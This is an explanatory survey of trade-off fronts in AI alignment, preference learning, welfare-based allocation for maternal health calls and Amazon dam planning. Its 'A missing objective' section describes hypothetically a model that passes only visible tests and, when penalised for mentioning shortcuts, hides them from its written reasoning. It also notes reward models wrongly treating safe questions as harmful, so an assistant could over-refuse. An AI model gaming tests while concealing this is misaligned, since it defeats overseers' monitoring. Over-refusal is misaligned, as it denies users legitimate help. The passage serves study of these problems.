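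The evidence covers a range of trade-offs, with five weights for each of four models on BeaverTails. The paper reports a better helpfulness–harmlessness front than the two competing methods. When harmlessness had most of the weight, though, RACO was slightly less harmless and much more helpful, so its result there partly reflects a different compromise. GPT-5.1 also compared the responses, with instructions to put harmlessness first. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won all eight match-ups, with win rates of 53% to 77%. At 0.5, it narrowly lost three of the eight. The team also tuned the setting c separately for different models, between 0.4 and 0.8, while a plain weighted sum has no such setting.

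**PLC** (Pareto-Lenient Consensus) allows temporary losses. Tan and colleagues argue that methods which avoid every loss can get stuck at a poor compromise, when a better one lies beyond a stretch where one objective has to get worse first. For each token, PLC estimates an *advantage* on every objective, which is how much better the token is than the model's usual choice. If the advantage is negative on one objective and the others gain overall, PLC multiplies the negative one by

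m = 2 / (1 + e^(S/τ)),

where S is the weighted gain on the other objectives and τ is a setting that works best when small, around 0.01 to 0.05.

Suppose a token has an advantage of +1 for helpfulness and −5 for harmlessness, weighted 0.5 each. The weighted sum is −2, so ordinary training would make the token less likely. With τ = 0.05, m is practically zero and the total becomes +0.5, so PLC makes the token more likely. The size of the harm doesn't affect m, and with only two objectives, the user's weights don't either.

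Tan and colleagues prove that this leniency fades as the possible gains run out, but they acknowledge that the proof's assumptions may fail in noisy training. For an objective like harmlessness, where a single very bad response can matter more than many slightly better ones, a designer should at least cap the loss that PLC can ignore.

The measured results don't show the damage this example might suggest. At equal weights, an AI judge gave PLC's 8-billion-parameter model 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, compared with 5.18 and 8.87 for GAPO. When Tan and colleagues traced fronts at six weights, PLC's hypervolume on BeaverTails was about 32% larger than that of RiC, which puts target scores in the prompt.

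### Learning the reward from people

All these methods need someone to supply the separate rewards. *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration* (Liu, Kong and Zhang) has a language model write them as formulas, then learns their weights from human choices. Suppose a person prefers a robot run that scores (5, 2) on two rewards to one that scores (3, 3). If w is the weight on the first reward and 1 − w the weight on the second, then 5w + 2(1 − w) must exceed 3w + 3(1 − w), so w is above 1/3. Each further choice narrows the range, and anyone can read the resulting weights.

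On two simulated tasks, unlocking a door and opening a window, robots trained this way succeeded nearly as often as robots trained with rewards written by experts. On a third, opening a cabinet, they succeeded more often. The method is designed to find the one trade-off that the person prefers, so the experiments provide little evidence about the rest of the front.

Mu and colleagues learn a separate reward for each objective from comparisons of behaviour. Each training example consists of two short stretches of behaviour, a weight vector, and a judgement of which stretch is better under those weights. They train a network to output the rewards so that their weighted sum predicts the judgements. Their policy takes the weights as an input, so it can cover many trade-offs. They report that it performed as well as a policy trained on the true rewards in standard tests, and better in an energy-management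 task and a highway-driving task.

Most people can say which of two drives was safer, but it is much harder to say which was better if safety counts for 70% and speed for 30%. Neither approach can learn about something that the people making the comparisons never see.

### A missing objective

A front can also leave out something that matters. Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as writing code that passes only the tests the model can see. The model could take fewer shortcuts, or it could stop mentioning them. Say that mentioned shortcuts fall from 30% of tasks to 10%, while unmentioned ones rise from 10% to 35%.

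If the developer plots only two objectives, high task performance and few openly discussed shortcuts, and performance holds steady, the new model dominates the old one and the front appears to move outward. If the developer adds a third objective, few unmentioned shortcuts, the new model is better on one measure but much worse on another, so neither model dominates. The change is at best a trade-off, and probably a bad one, because hidden shortcuts are harder to catch.

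More weights or more even spacing wouldn't expose the problem, since every point on the chart would lack the same measurement. Whether one policy dominates another depends on which objectives are included. Adding an objective can't remove a policy from the front, except in the case of exact ties, but it can add policies that previously appeared dominated.

Tests of helpfulness and harmlessness can have the same kind of gap. In their comparison judged by GPT-4o, Li and colleagues measured helpfulness on 129 prompts unlikely to lead to harmful content, and harmlessness on 83 prompts designed to provoke it. Huang and colleagues also used separate sets of ordinary and harmful requests. Neither pair of tests focuses on safe questions that sound dangerous, which the harmlessness-trained reward models got wrong 94% of the time. An assistant could therefore improve on both measures while refusing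 more of those questions.

Adding the missing measure to the reward can recreate the problem. If developers penalize every hidden shortcut that a detector finds, training may favour the shortcuts that the detector misses. It is safer to keep some measures out of training and use them only as checks.

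## How are trade-off fronts used to allocate scarce resources?

When a health programme can't help everyone, the benefit to each group of people can be a separate objective. An allocation is on the trade-off front if the programme can't give one group more benefit without giving another less.

Suppose a programme can divide its help among three groups in two ways, with benefits of (10, 10, 1) or (6, 6, 5). Neither dominates the other. The first does more good in total, but the second does far more for the third group. A *welfare function* settles the choice by turning the benefits into a single number. One widely used family is the *generalized p-mean*:

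M_p(x) = ( (x₁^p + … + x_N^p) / N )^(1/p),

where x₁, …, x_N are the benefits to the N groups, all positive, and p is at most 1. At p = 0 we use the limit of this formula, which is the geometric mean. As p falls towards −∞, the p-mean approaches the smallest benefit.

| Welfare function | p | (10, 10, 1) | (6, 6, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (utilitarian) | 1 | 7 | 5.67 |
| Geometric mean (Nash) | 0 | 4.64 | 5.65 |
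| Worst-off group (egalitarian) | −∞ | 1 | 5 |

Lowering p gives more influence to the groups with the least. The two allocations score equally when p is about 0.38, so a programme that prefers (10, 10, 1) needs a higher p.

Unlike a weighted sum, a p-mean with p below 1 can pick unsupported points. For example, (4, 4) has a geometric mean of 4, which is higher than the 3.16 for (10, 1) or (1, 10).

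### A portfolio for every welfare function

Staff may disagree about p, and a small change in p can change which policy is best. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for a small *portfolio* of policies. For every p up to 1, the portfolio must contain a policy whose p-mean is at least α times the best achievable p-mean, where α is a factor the user picks, such as 0.9.

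The algorithm works upwards from a low p:

1. Start at p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α), and add the best policy for p₀ to the portfolio.
2. Set a to the current p and b to 1.
3. Compare the current policy's p-mean at a with the best achievable p-mean at b. If the first is at least α times the second, go to step 5.
4. Otherwise, find the best achievable p-mean at the midpoint q between a and b. If the current policy's p-mean at a is at least √α times that, raise a to q. If not, lower b to q. Return to step 3.
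5. If b is 1, stop. Otherwise, add the best policy for p = b and return to step 2 with that p.

The guarantee depends on the fact that a p-mean never falls as p rises. If the check in step 3 succeeds, then for any q between a and b,

policy's p-mean at q ≥ its p-mean at a ≥ α · (best at b) ≥ α · (best at q).

The same reasoning covers the values of p that the search passed when it raised a. Below p₀, the smallest benefit is at least α times the p-mean, so the first policy is good enough there too.

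With our two allocations and α = 0.9, p₀ is about −10.4, and (6, 6, 5) is the best allocation there. After seven midpoints, a is 0.46 and b is 0.55. The p-mean of (6, 6, 5) at 0.46 is 5.66, and the best p-mean at 0.55 is 6.09, so the ratio is 0.93 and the check succeeds. The algorithm then adds (10, 10, 1), which is best for every higher p. With α = 0.8, (6, 6, 5) alone would be enough, because its p-mean never falls below 81% of the best.

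A stricter factor can require more policies. If the largest possible reward is κ times the smallest, the portfolio has at most

1 + 2 · ln κ / ln(1/α)

policies. Each time the search stops short of p = 1, the best achievable p-mean has grown by a factor of at least 1/√α, and it can't grow by more than κ in total. With κ = 10, the limit is 21 policies for α = 0.8, 44 for α = 0.9 and 459 for α = 0.99. It doesn't depend on the number of groups.

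The search can take a lot of computation, because every midpoint requires finding the best policy for another p. Kim and colleagues offer a version that takes less computation but lacks the guarantee. It finds the best policies for a low p and for p = 1, then repeatedly tries the midpoint of whichever interval seems worst covered until it uses up a fixed budget.

### Taxis, disaster relief and health calls

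They tested both versions on three problems:

- **Taxi.** A simulated taxi on a 6 × 6 grid divides its time among four routes, some easier to serve than others.
- **Disaster relief.** An agency divides aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods that differ in income, population density and distance from infrastructure. The algorithm chooses from 10,000 ready-made policies.
- **Health calls.** A programme decides which of 2,100 mothers in India should get a phone call from a health worker in each of 12 weeks. The algorithm chooses from 200 policies, each built to favour different groups.

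The scores below are the lowest fraction of the best p-mean that each portfolio reached over a grid of values of p.

| Problem | Policies in portfolio | Full algorithm | Searches it needed | Cheaper version | Random values of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 44 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Taxi | 8 | 0.87 | 118 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 144 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Disaster relief | 2 | 0.904 | 9 | 0.921 | 0.890 |
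| Disaster relief | 5 | 1.000 | 62 | 0.921 | 0.889 |
| Health calls | 1 | 0.924 | 2 | 0.938 | 0.716 |
| Health calls | 3 | 0.982 | 15 | 0.938 | 0.929 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 | 69 | 0.990 | 0.953 |

The portfolios were much smaller than the theoretical limit. The version that needed only one search per policy took less computation and usually came close to the full algorithm. Choosing policies at random did worst in almost every case.

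The guarantee can fail. The taxi portfolio with eight policies scored 0.87 against a target of 0.9, probably because reinforcement learning didn't always find the best policy for a given p. A score of 1.000 means only that a portfolio matched the best of the ready-made policies.

In the health problem, a single policy came within 8% of the best under every welfare function, so the choice of p made little difference to the overall score, though it could still make a large difference to particular groups. With α set to 0.60, the algorithm returned three policies with clearly different effects across age and education groups. Staff can compare each group's total reward under each policy with its total under a default policy that values everyone's listening equally, which is easier to discuss than a value of p.

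### What the portfolio leaves out

A p-mean treats all groups alike, so swapping two groups' benefits doesn't change it. That is reasonable for impartial welfare, but a p-mean can't reflect a reason to put one group first. Suppose we add a third allocation, (12, 2, 2), to the original two. It is on the front because it gives the first group the most, and a weighted sum with 80% of the weight on that group selects it. No p-mean with p up to 1 selects it, because (6, 6, 5) has a higher p-mean for every such p.

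Kim and colleagues argue that a whole front is usually too large to compute and gives decision-makers little guidance on how to choose. A portfolio helps a programme that has accepted equal treatment of groups and is unsure only how much inequality to tolerate. A programme that wants to prioritize the poorest mothers needs other parts of the front.

The ranking of allocations can also depend on the units. If we measure the third group's benefit on a scale with ten times as many points, the allocations become (10, 10, 10) and (6, 6, 50). The worst-off group now scores higher under the first allocation, and the average is higher under the second, so both comparisons have reversed. Only the geometric mean ranks the allocations as before.

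### Restless bandits

The health calls come from a real programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends pregnant women and new mothers weekly automated voice messages with health advice. Many stop listening, and health workers can phone only a few of them each week. In the simulations, there are 2,100 mothers and health workers can make 210 calls a week.

A *restless bandit* models this kind of repeated choice. Each mother is an "arm", and calling her is "pulling" the arm. She is engaged if she listens to a message for more than 30 seconds, and not engaged otherwise. Her chance of being engaged next week depends on her current state and on whether she gets a call. The arms are "restless" because they can change state even when nobody pulls them.

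Finding the best plan for thousands of arms is computationally intractable, so programmes use a shortcut called the *Whittle index*. A mother's index is the subsidy, paid to the planner for not calling her, at which calling and not calling are equally good. Each week, health workers call the mothers with the highest indices.

If we look only one week ahead, the index is the expected gain from a call. Suppose Asha has a 30% chance of listening without a call and a 70% chance with one, while Meera's chances are 80% and 90%. The index is 0.4 for Asha and 0.1 for Meera, so Asha gets the call. If the reward function counts Meera's listening five times as much because she belongs to a priority group, her index rises to 0.5 and she gets the call instead. This increases expected listening in Meera's group but reduces the total across both women.

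*Decisions and Deployment* (2026) covers SAHELI, a five-year project on restless bandits for maternal and child health. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that such policies have reduced the drop in engagement by about 30% in real use. But the standard reward counts every mother equally, and rewriting it by hand for each new priority takes time and expertise.

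Behari and colleagues had a language model, Gemini Pro, write the reward function from a plain-English request:

1. The language model proposes reward functions as computer code. For "older mothers", it might write s + 0.2s × (oldest age group), where s is 1 if a mother is engaged and 0 if not.
2. A simulation works out a calling policy for each proposal and reports how the benefits are spread by age, income and education.
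3. The language model picks the proposal whose results best fit the request, and uses it as an example in the next round.

Simulated tests on 16 requests used a scale on which random calls scored 0 and a human-written reward function scored 1. The standard reward averaged 0.57, and DLM averaged 0.93. Vague requests were harder. When the request was for mothers who find technology difficult, the human-written function favoured those who relied on a husband's or relative's phone. One of the language model's versions also favoured mothers who couldn't read or who took calls in the evening.

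### When a request names two groups

A request to favour older mothers and those with low incomes has two objectives, and a reward function can serve one group at the other's expense. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, found that DLM sometimes picked a reward function that strongly favoured one group, and sometimes one that another candidate dominated. A reward function can also affect groups the request didn't mention. In one example, a request to prioritize low-income mothers reduced engagement among the highly educated.

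Their Social Choice Language Model (SCLM) still uses a language model to write the candidates, but takes the final choice away from it:

1. The language model writes 20 candidate reward functions over five rounds.
2. A simulation scores each candidate on every part of the request. In a cheaper version, a language model gives the scores.
3. The user chooses a welfare function, such as the sum, the product or the minimum of the scores.
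4. SCLM returns the candidate with the highest result.

The user can therefore see the candidates' scores and decide how to balance them. Verma and colleagues tested 12 two-group requests on 15 versions of the ARMMAN problem. They measured the change in each group's engagement relative to the standard reward:

| Method | Sum of the two groups' changes | Lower of the two changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function from a single query | −0.9% | −7.3% |
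| DLM | 6.2% | −5.3% |
| SCLM, highest sum | 21.5% | 2.2% |
| SCLM, highest product | 20.6% | 2.1% |
| SCLM, highest minimum | 11.5% | 2.1% |
| SCLM, highest sum, scored by a language model | 8.7% | −6.5% |

With simulated scores, SCLM clearly did better than DLM on both measures. With language-model scores, it raised the sum slightly but did no better for the group that gained less.

Choosing the highest minimum was supposed to protect that group. On average, the group gained no more than it did under the highest sum, and the two groups became more equal mostly because the other group's gain fell from about 19% to 9%. The rule may have failed to help because SCLM judges candidates with reward functions that the language model wrote for each part of the request, while the test measured engagement only in the most extreme age, income or education bracket.

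The definition of a group also changes the result a lot. When "low income" meant only the lowest bracket, the best version of SCLM raised the sum by 21.5%. The gain fell to 10.6% with the lowest two brackets and became a loss of 3.4% with the lowest three. The other methods also did worse with broader groups. Some of the benefit to the poorest mothers may therefore have come from mothers who were nearly as poor.

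SCLM can also treat side effects as objectives. A user can add "don't change how benefits are spread by education" to a request, and SCLM uses the Wasserstein distance to score how far each candidate shifts that distribution. Adding such clauses cut unwanted shifts by about two thirds, from 0.316 to 0.099, while the benefit to the requested groups stayed at least as high. When DLM received the same instructions in its prompt, shifts fell only from 0.302 to 0.276, and the benefit to the requested groups disappeared.

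Total engagement fell by 5.4% when SCLM considered only the priority groups. Adding a clause about total engagement reduced that loss to 3.9%, but also reduced the summed gain for the priority groups from 13.1% to 8.9%.

A theorem limits the loss from inaccurate scores. If every estimated score lies between α and 1/α times the true one, the chosen candidate's welfare falls short of the best by at most a fraction 1 − α², or 19% when α = 0.9. However, the theorem assumes positive scores, and the simulated scores are percentage changes, which can be negative. A more basic problem is that health workers had made too few calls to measure the calls' effects precisely, so the simulation combined real data on how mothers behave without a call with made-up effects of calling them.

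### Training on uncertain judgements

DLM and SCLM run many simulations for each request. They also used a large commercial model, which a charity with private health data may not be able to use. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a small open model, Phi-3 Mini, to write the reward function directly.

The DPO-PRO study collected 9,500 pairs of reward functions for 190 requests and asked another language model ten times which function in each pair was better. Those judgements are unreliable because the quality of a reward function depends on the calls it leads to. DPO-PRO therefore assumes that the recorded preference may be wrong in the direction that would hurt the model most.

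If a share q of the judgements favours the first function, DPO-PRO allows the true share to lie within √(ρq(1 − q)) of q, where ρ sets how cautious the method is. For example, if q is 0.6, ρ is 0.1 and the model already favours the first function, DPO-PRO trains it as if the share were about 0.45. It makes no adjustment when the judges are unanimous, so the model learns to be confident only when they agree.

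The team tested the models using reward functions written by people. They also repeated the training after flipping preferences with a probability of 30%.

| Method | Reward, original judgements | Reward, with flipped preferences |
|---|---|---|
| DLM with Gemini 2.0 (no training) | 6,073 | – |
| Ordinary DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 5,678 | 5,808 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.3 | 5,797 | 5,905 |

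DPO-PRO did better than ordinary DPO and came within about 5% of DLM. The compute needed to run it doesn't grow with the number of mothers, while DLM's does. Oddly, every trained model improved when the team added noise. They suggest that the original judgements were already noisy and that the extra noise reduced overfitting. The results were less clear when a language model judged the allocations. DLM won 24.8% of its comparisons with a reference policy, DPO-PRO won between 13.5% and 17.8%, and one version of DPO-PRO did worse than ordinary DPO.

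This experiment tested how well a model carries out a request, so it gives little evidence about fairness to other groups. In one example, where the request was to favour young and elderly mothers, ordinary DPO also gave extra reward for low income and little education. DPO-PRO dropped income but kept education, so less-educated mothers would still have received more calls than the request implied. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) calls for systematic study of how reliable such reward functions are when objectives conflict.

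### Dams in the Amazon

A dam planner also has to decide where to use a limited resource, in this case a river. In *Reducing adverse impacts of Amazon hydropower expansion*, Flecker, Shi and colleagues (2022) studied 158 dams that were operating or under construction in the Amazon basin and 351 more that developers or governments had proposed. They considered energy and five environmental criteria:

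- how well connected the river network stays, which matters to migrating fish and river transport
- how much sediment reaches the floodplains, where it fertilizes farmland
- how much reservoirs disturb the natural flow
- the threat to fish diversity
- greenhouse gas emissions from reservoirs

If we count the harms as negative scores, all six are objectives to maximize.

Each plan is a list of dams to build, and 509 dams give 2⁵⁰⁹ possible plans, or about 10¹⁵³. The team approximated the front with *dynamic programming*, which solves a large problem by combining solutions to smaller ones. A river network branches like a tree, so this kind of algorithm can start at the headwaters:

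1. For each small tributary, list the combinations of dams and discard any that another dominates.
2. Where two rivers meet, combine their lists and discard the dominated combinations again.
3. Round the scores along the way, so that nearly identical combinations merge and the lists stay manageable.
4. Continue to the river's mouth, where the remaining combinations are plans for the whole basin.

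Finer rounding brings the result closer to the true front but takes longer. The method guarantees how close the approximation is, unlike a search that only tries many plans. It doesn't guarantee even spacing, and six objectives need far more points than two for the same coverage. Even so, about 30 plans were near a target of 80 gigawatts, with very different environmental effects.

### A good dam by one measure

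Flecker and colleagues judged each proposed dam by how often it appeared in plans on the front. This depended heavily on the criteria, with about 60% of the dams appearing in every optimal plan for at least one environmental criterion and in no optimal plan for another.

The best choice of dams depends on which objectives planners consider. The Cary Institute's *Reducing negative impacts of Amazon hydropower expansion on people and nature* (2022) explains that dams high in the Andes sit in steep valleys, so their reservoirs are small, flood less land and emit less methane. They also block fewer long-distance fish migrations than dams farther downstream. But Andean rivers carry most of the Amazon's nutrient-rich sediment, and dams there trap it. Planners would often choose these dams if they considered only energy and connectivity, but rarely if they considered only energy and sediment. In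 the analysis of all six objectives together, few dams appeared in most of the optimal plans.

Counting how often each dam appears in the computed plans is a rough way to rank dams, because the count depends on how those plans are spread along the front. If many plans lie in one stretch of the front, dams that suit that stretch will rank higher.

The region mattered as well. The table shows how many proposed dams appeared in at least half of the optimal plans for energy and sediment:

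| Location of the dams | Planning for that region alone | Planning for the whole basin |
|---|---|---|
| Three western sub-basins | 36 of 114 | 21 of 114 |
| Tapajós sub-basin, in the east | 70 of 144 | 142 of 144 |

The Tapajós carries little sediment, so its dams look much better when the comparison includes the muddy rivers of the west. Planning within national borders can miss such comparisons between rivers. If each country built half of its proposed capacity in the way that was best for its own rivers, the dams would trap substantially more sediment than under a coordinated plan with the same output.

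Many dams in Ecuador ranked low in the national analysis and high in the basin-wide one. They might still be poor choices, because the analysis left out earthquake risk and the cost of carrying electricity over long distances. It also left out how operators would run each dam, which can reduce some of the harm. Flecker and colleagues recommend using the front as a first filter to identify especially damaging projects, and still involving local people in choosing among the rest.

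### The cost of planning one dam at a time

The team measured the losses from past decisions by comparing the existing dams with the front that planners could have reached by choosing from all 509 sites at the start. The largest loss was in river connectivity, which fell by less than 10% between 1914, when the first dam was built, and 2012. Two large dams on the Madeira River and the Belo Monte dam on the Xingu then increased fragmentation by nearly 40%. Colorado State University's *Artificial intelligence enables strategic hydropower planning across Amazon basin* reports that one of the Madeira dams stops migratory fish from reaching Bolivia and Peru, where some of them spawn.

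Dams at other sites could have supplied the same power as the existing dams with little loss of connectivity. A coordinated plan could also have produced up to four times as much power with the same loss of connectivity. The existing dams were much closer to the trade-off front for flow and the other criteria.

The fourfold figure is an upper limit because the team calculated these losses one criterion at a time. The plan that gives this figure protects connectivity without regard to sediment, flow, fish diversity or emissions. A plan that also protected those could not produce more power for the same loss of connectivity, and would probably produce less.
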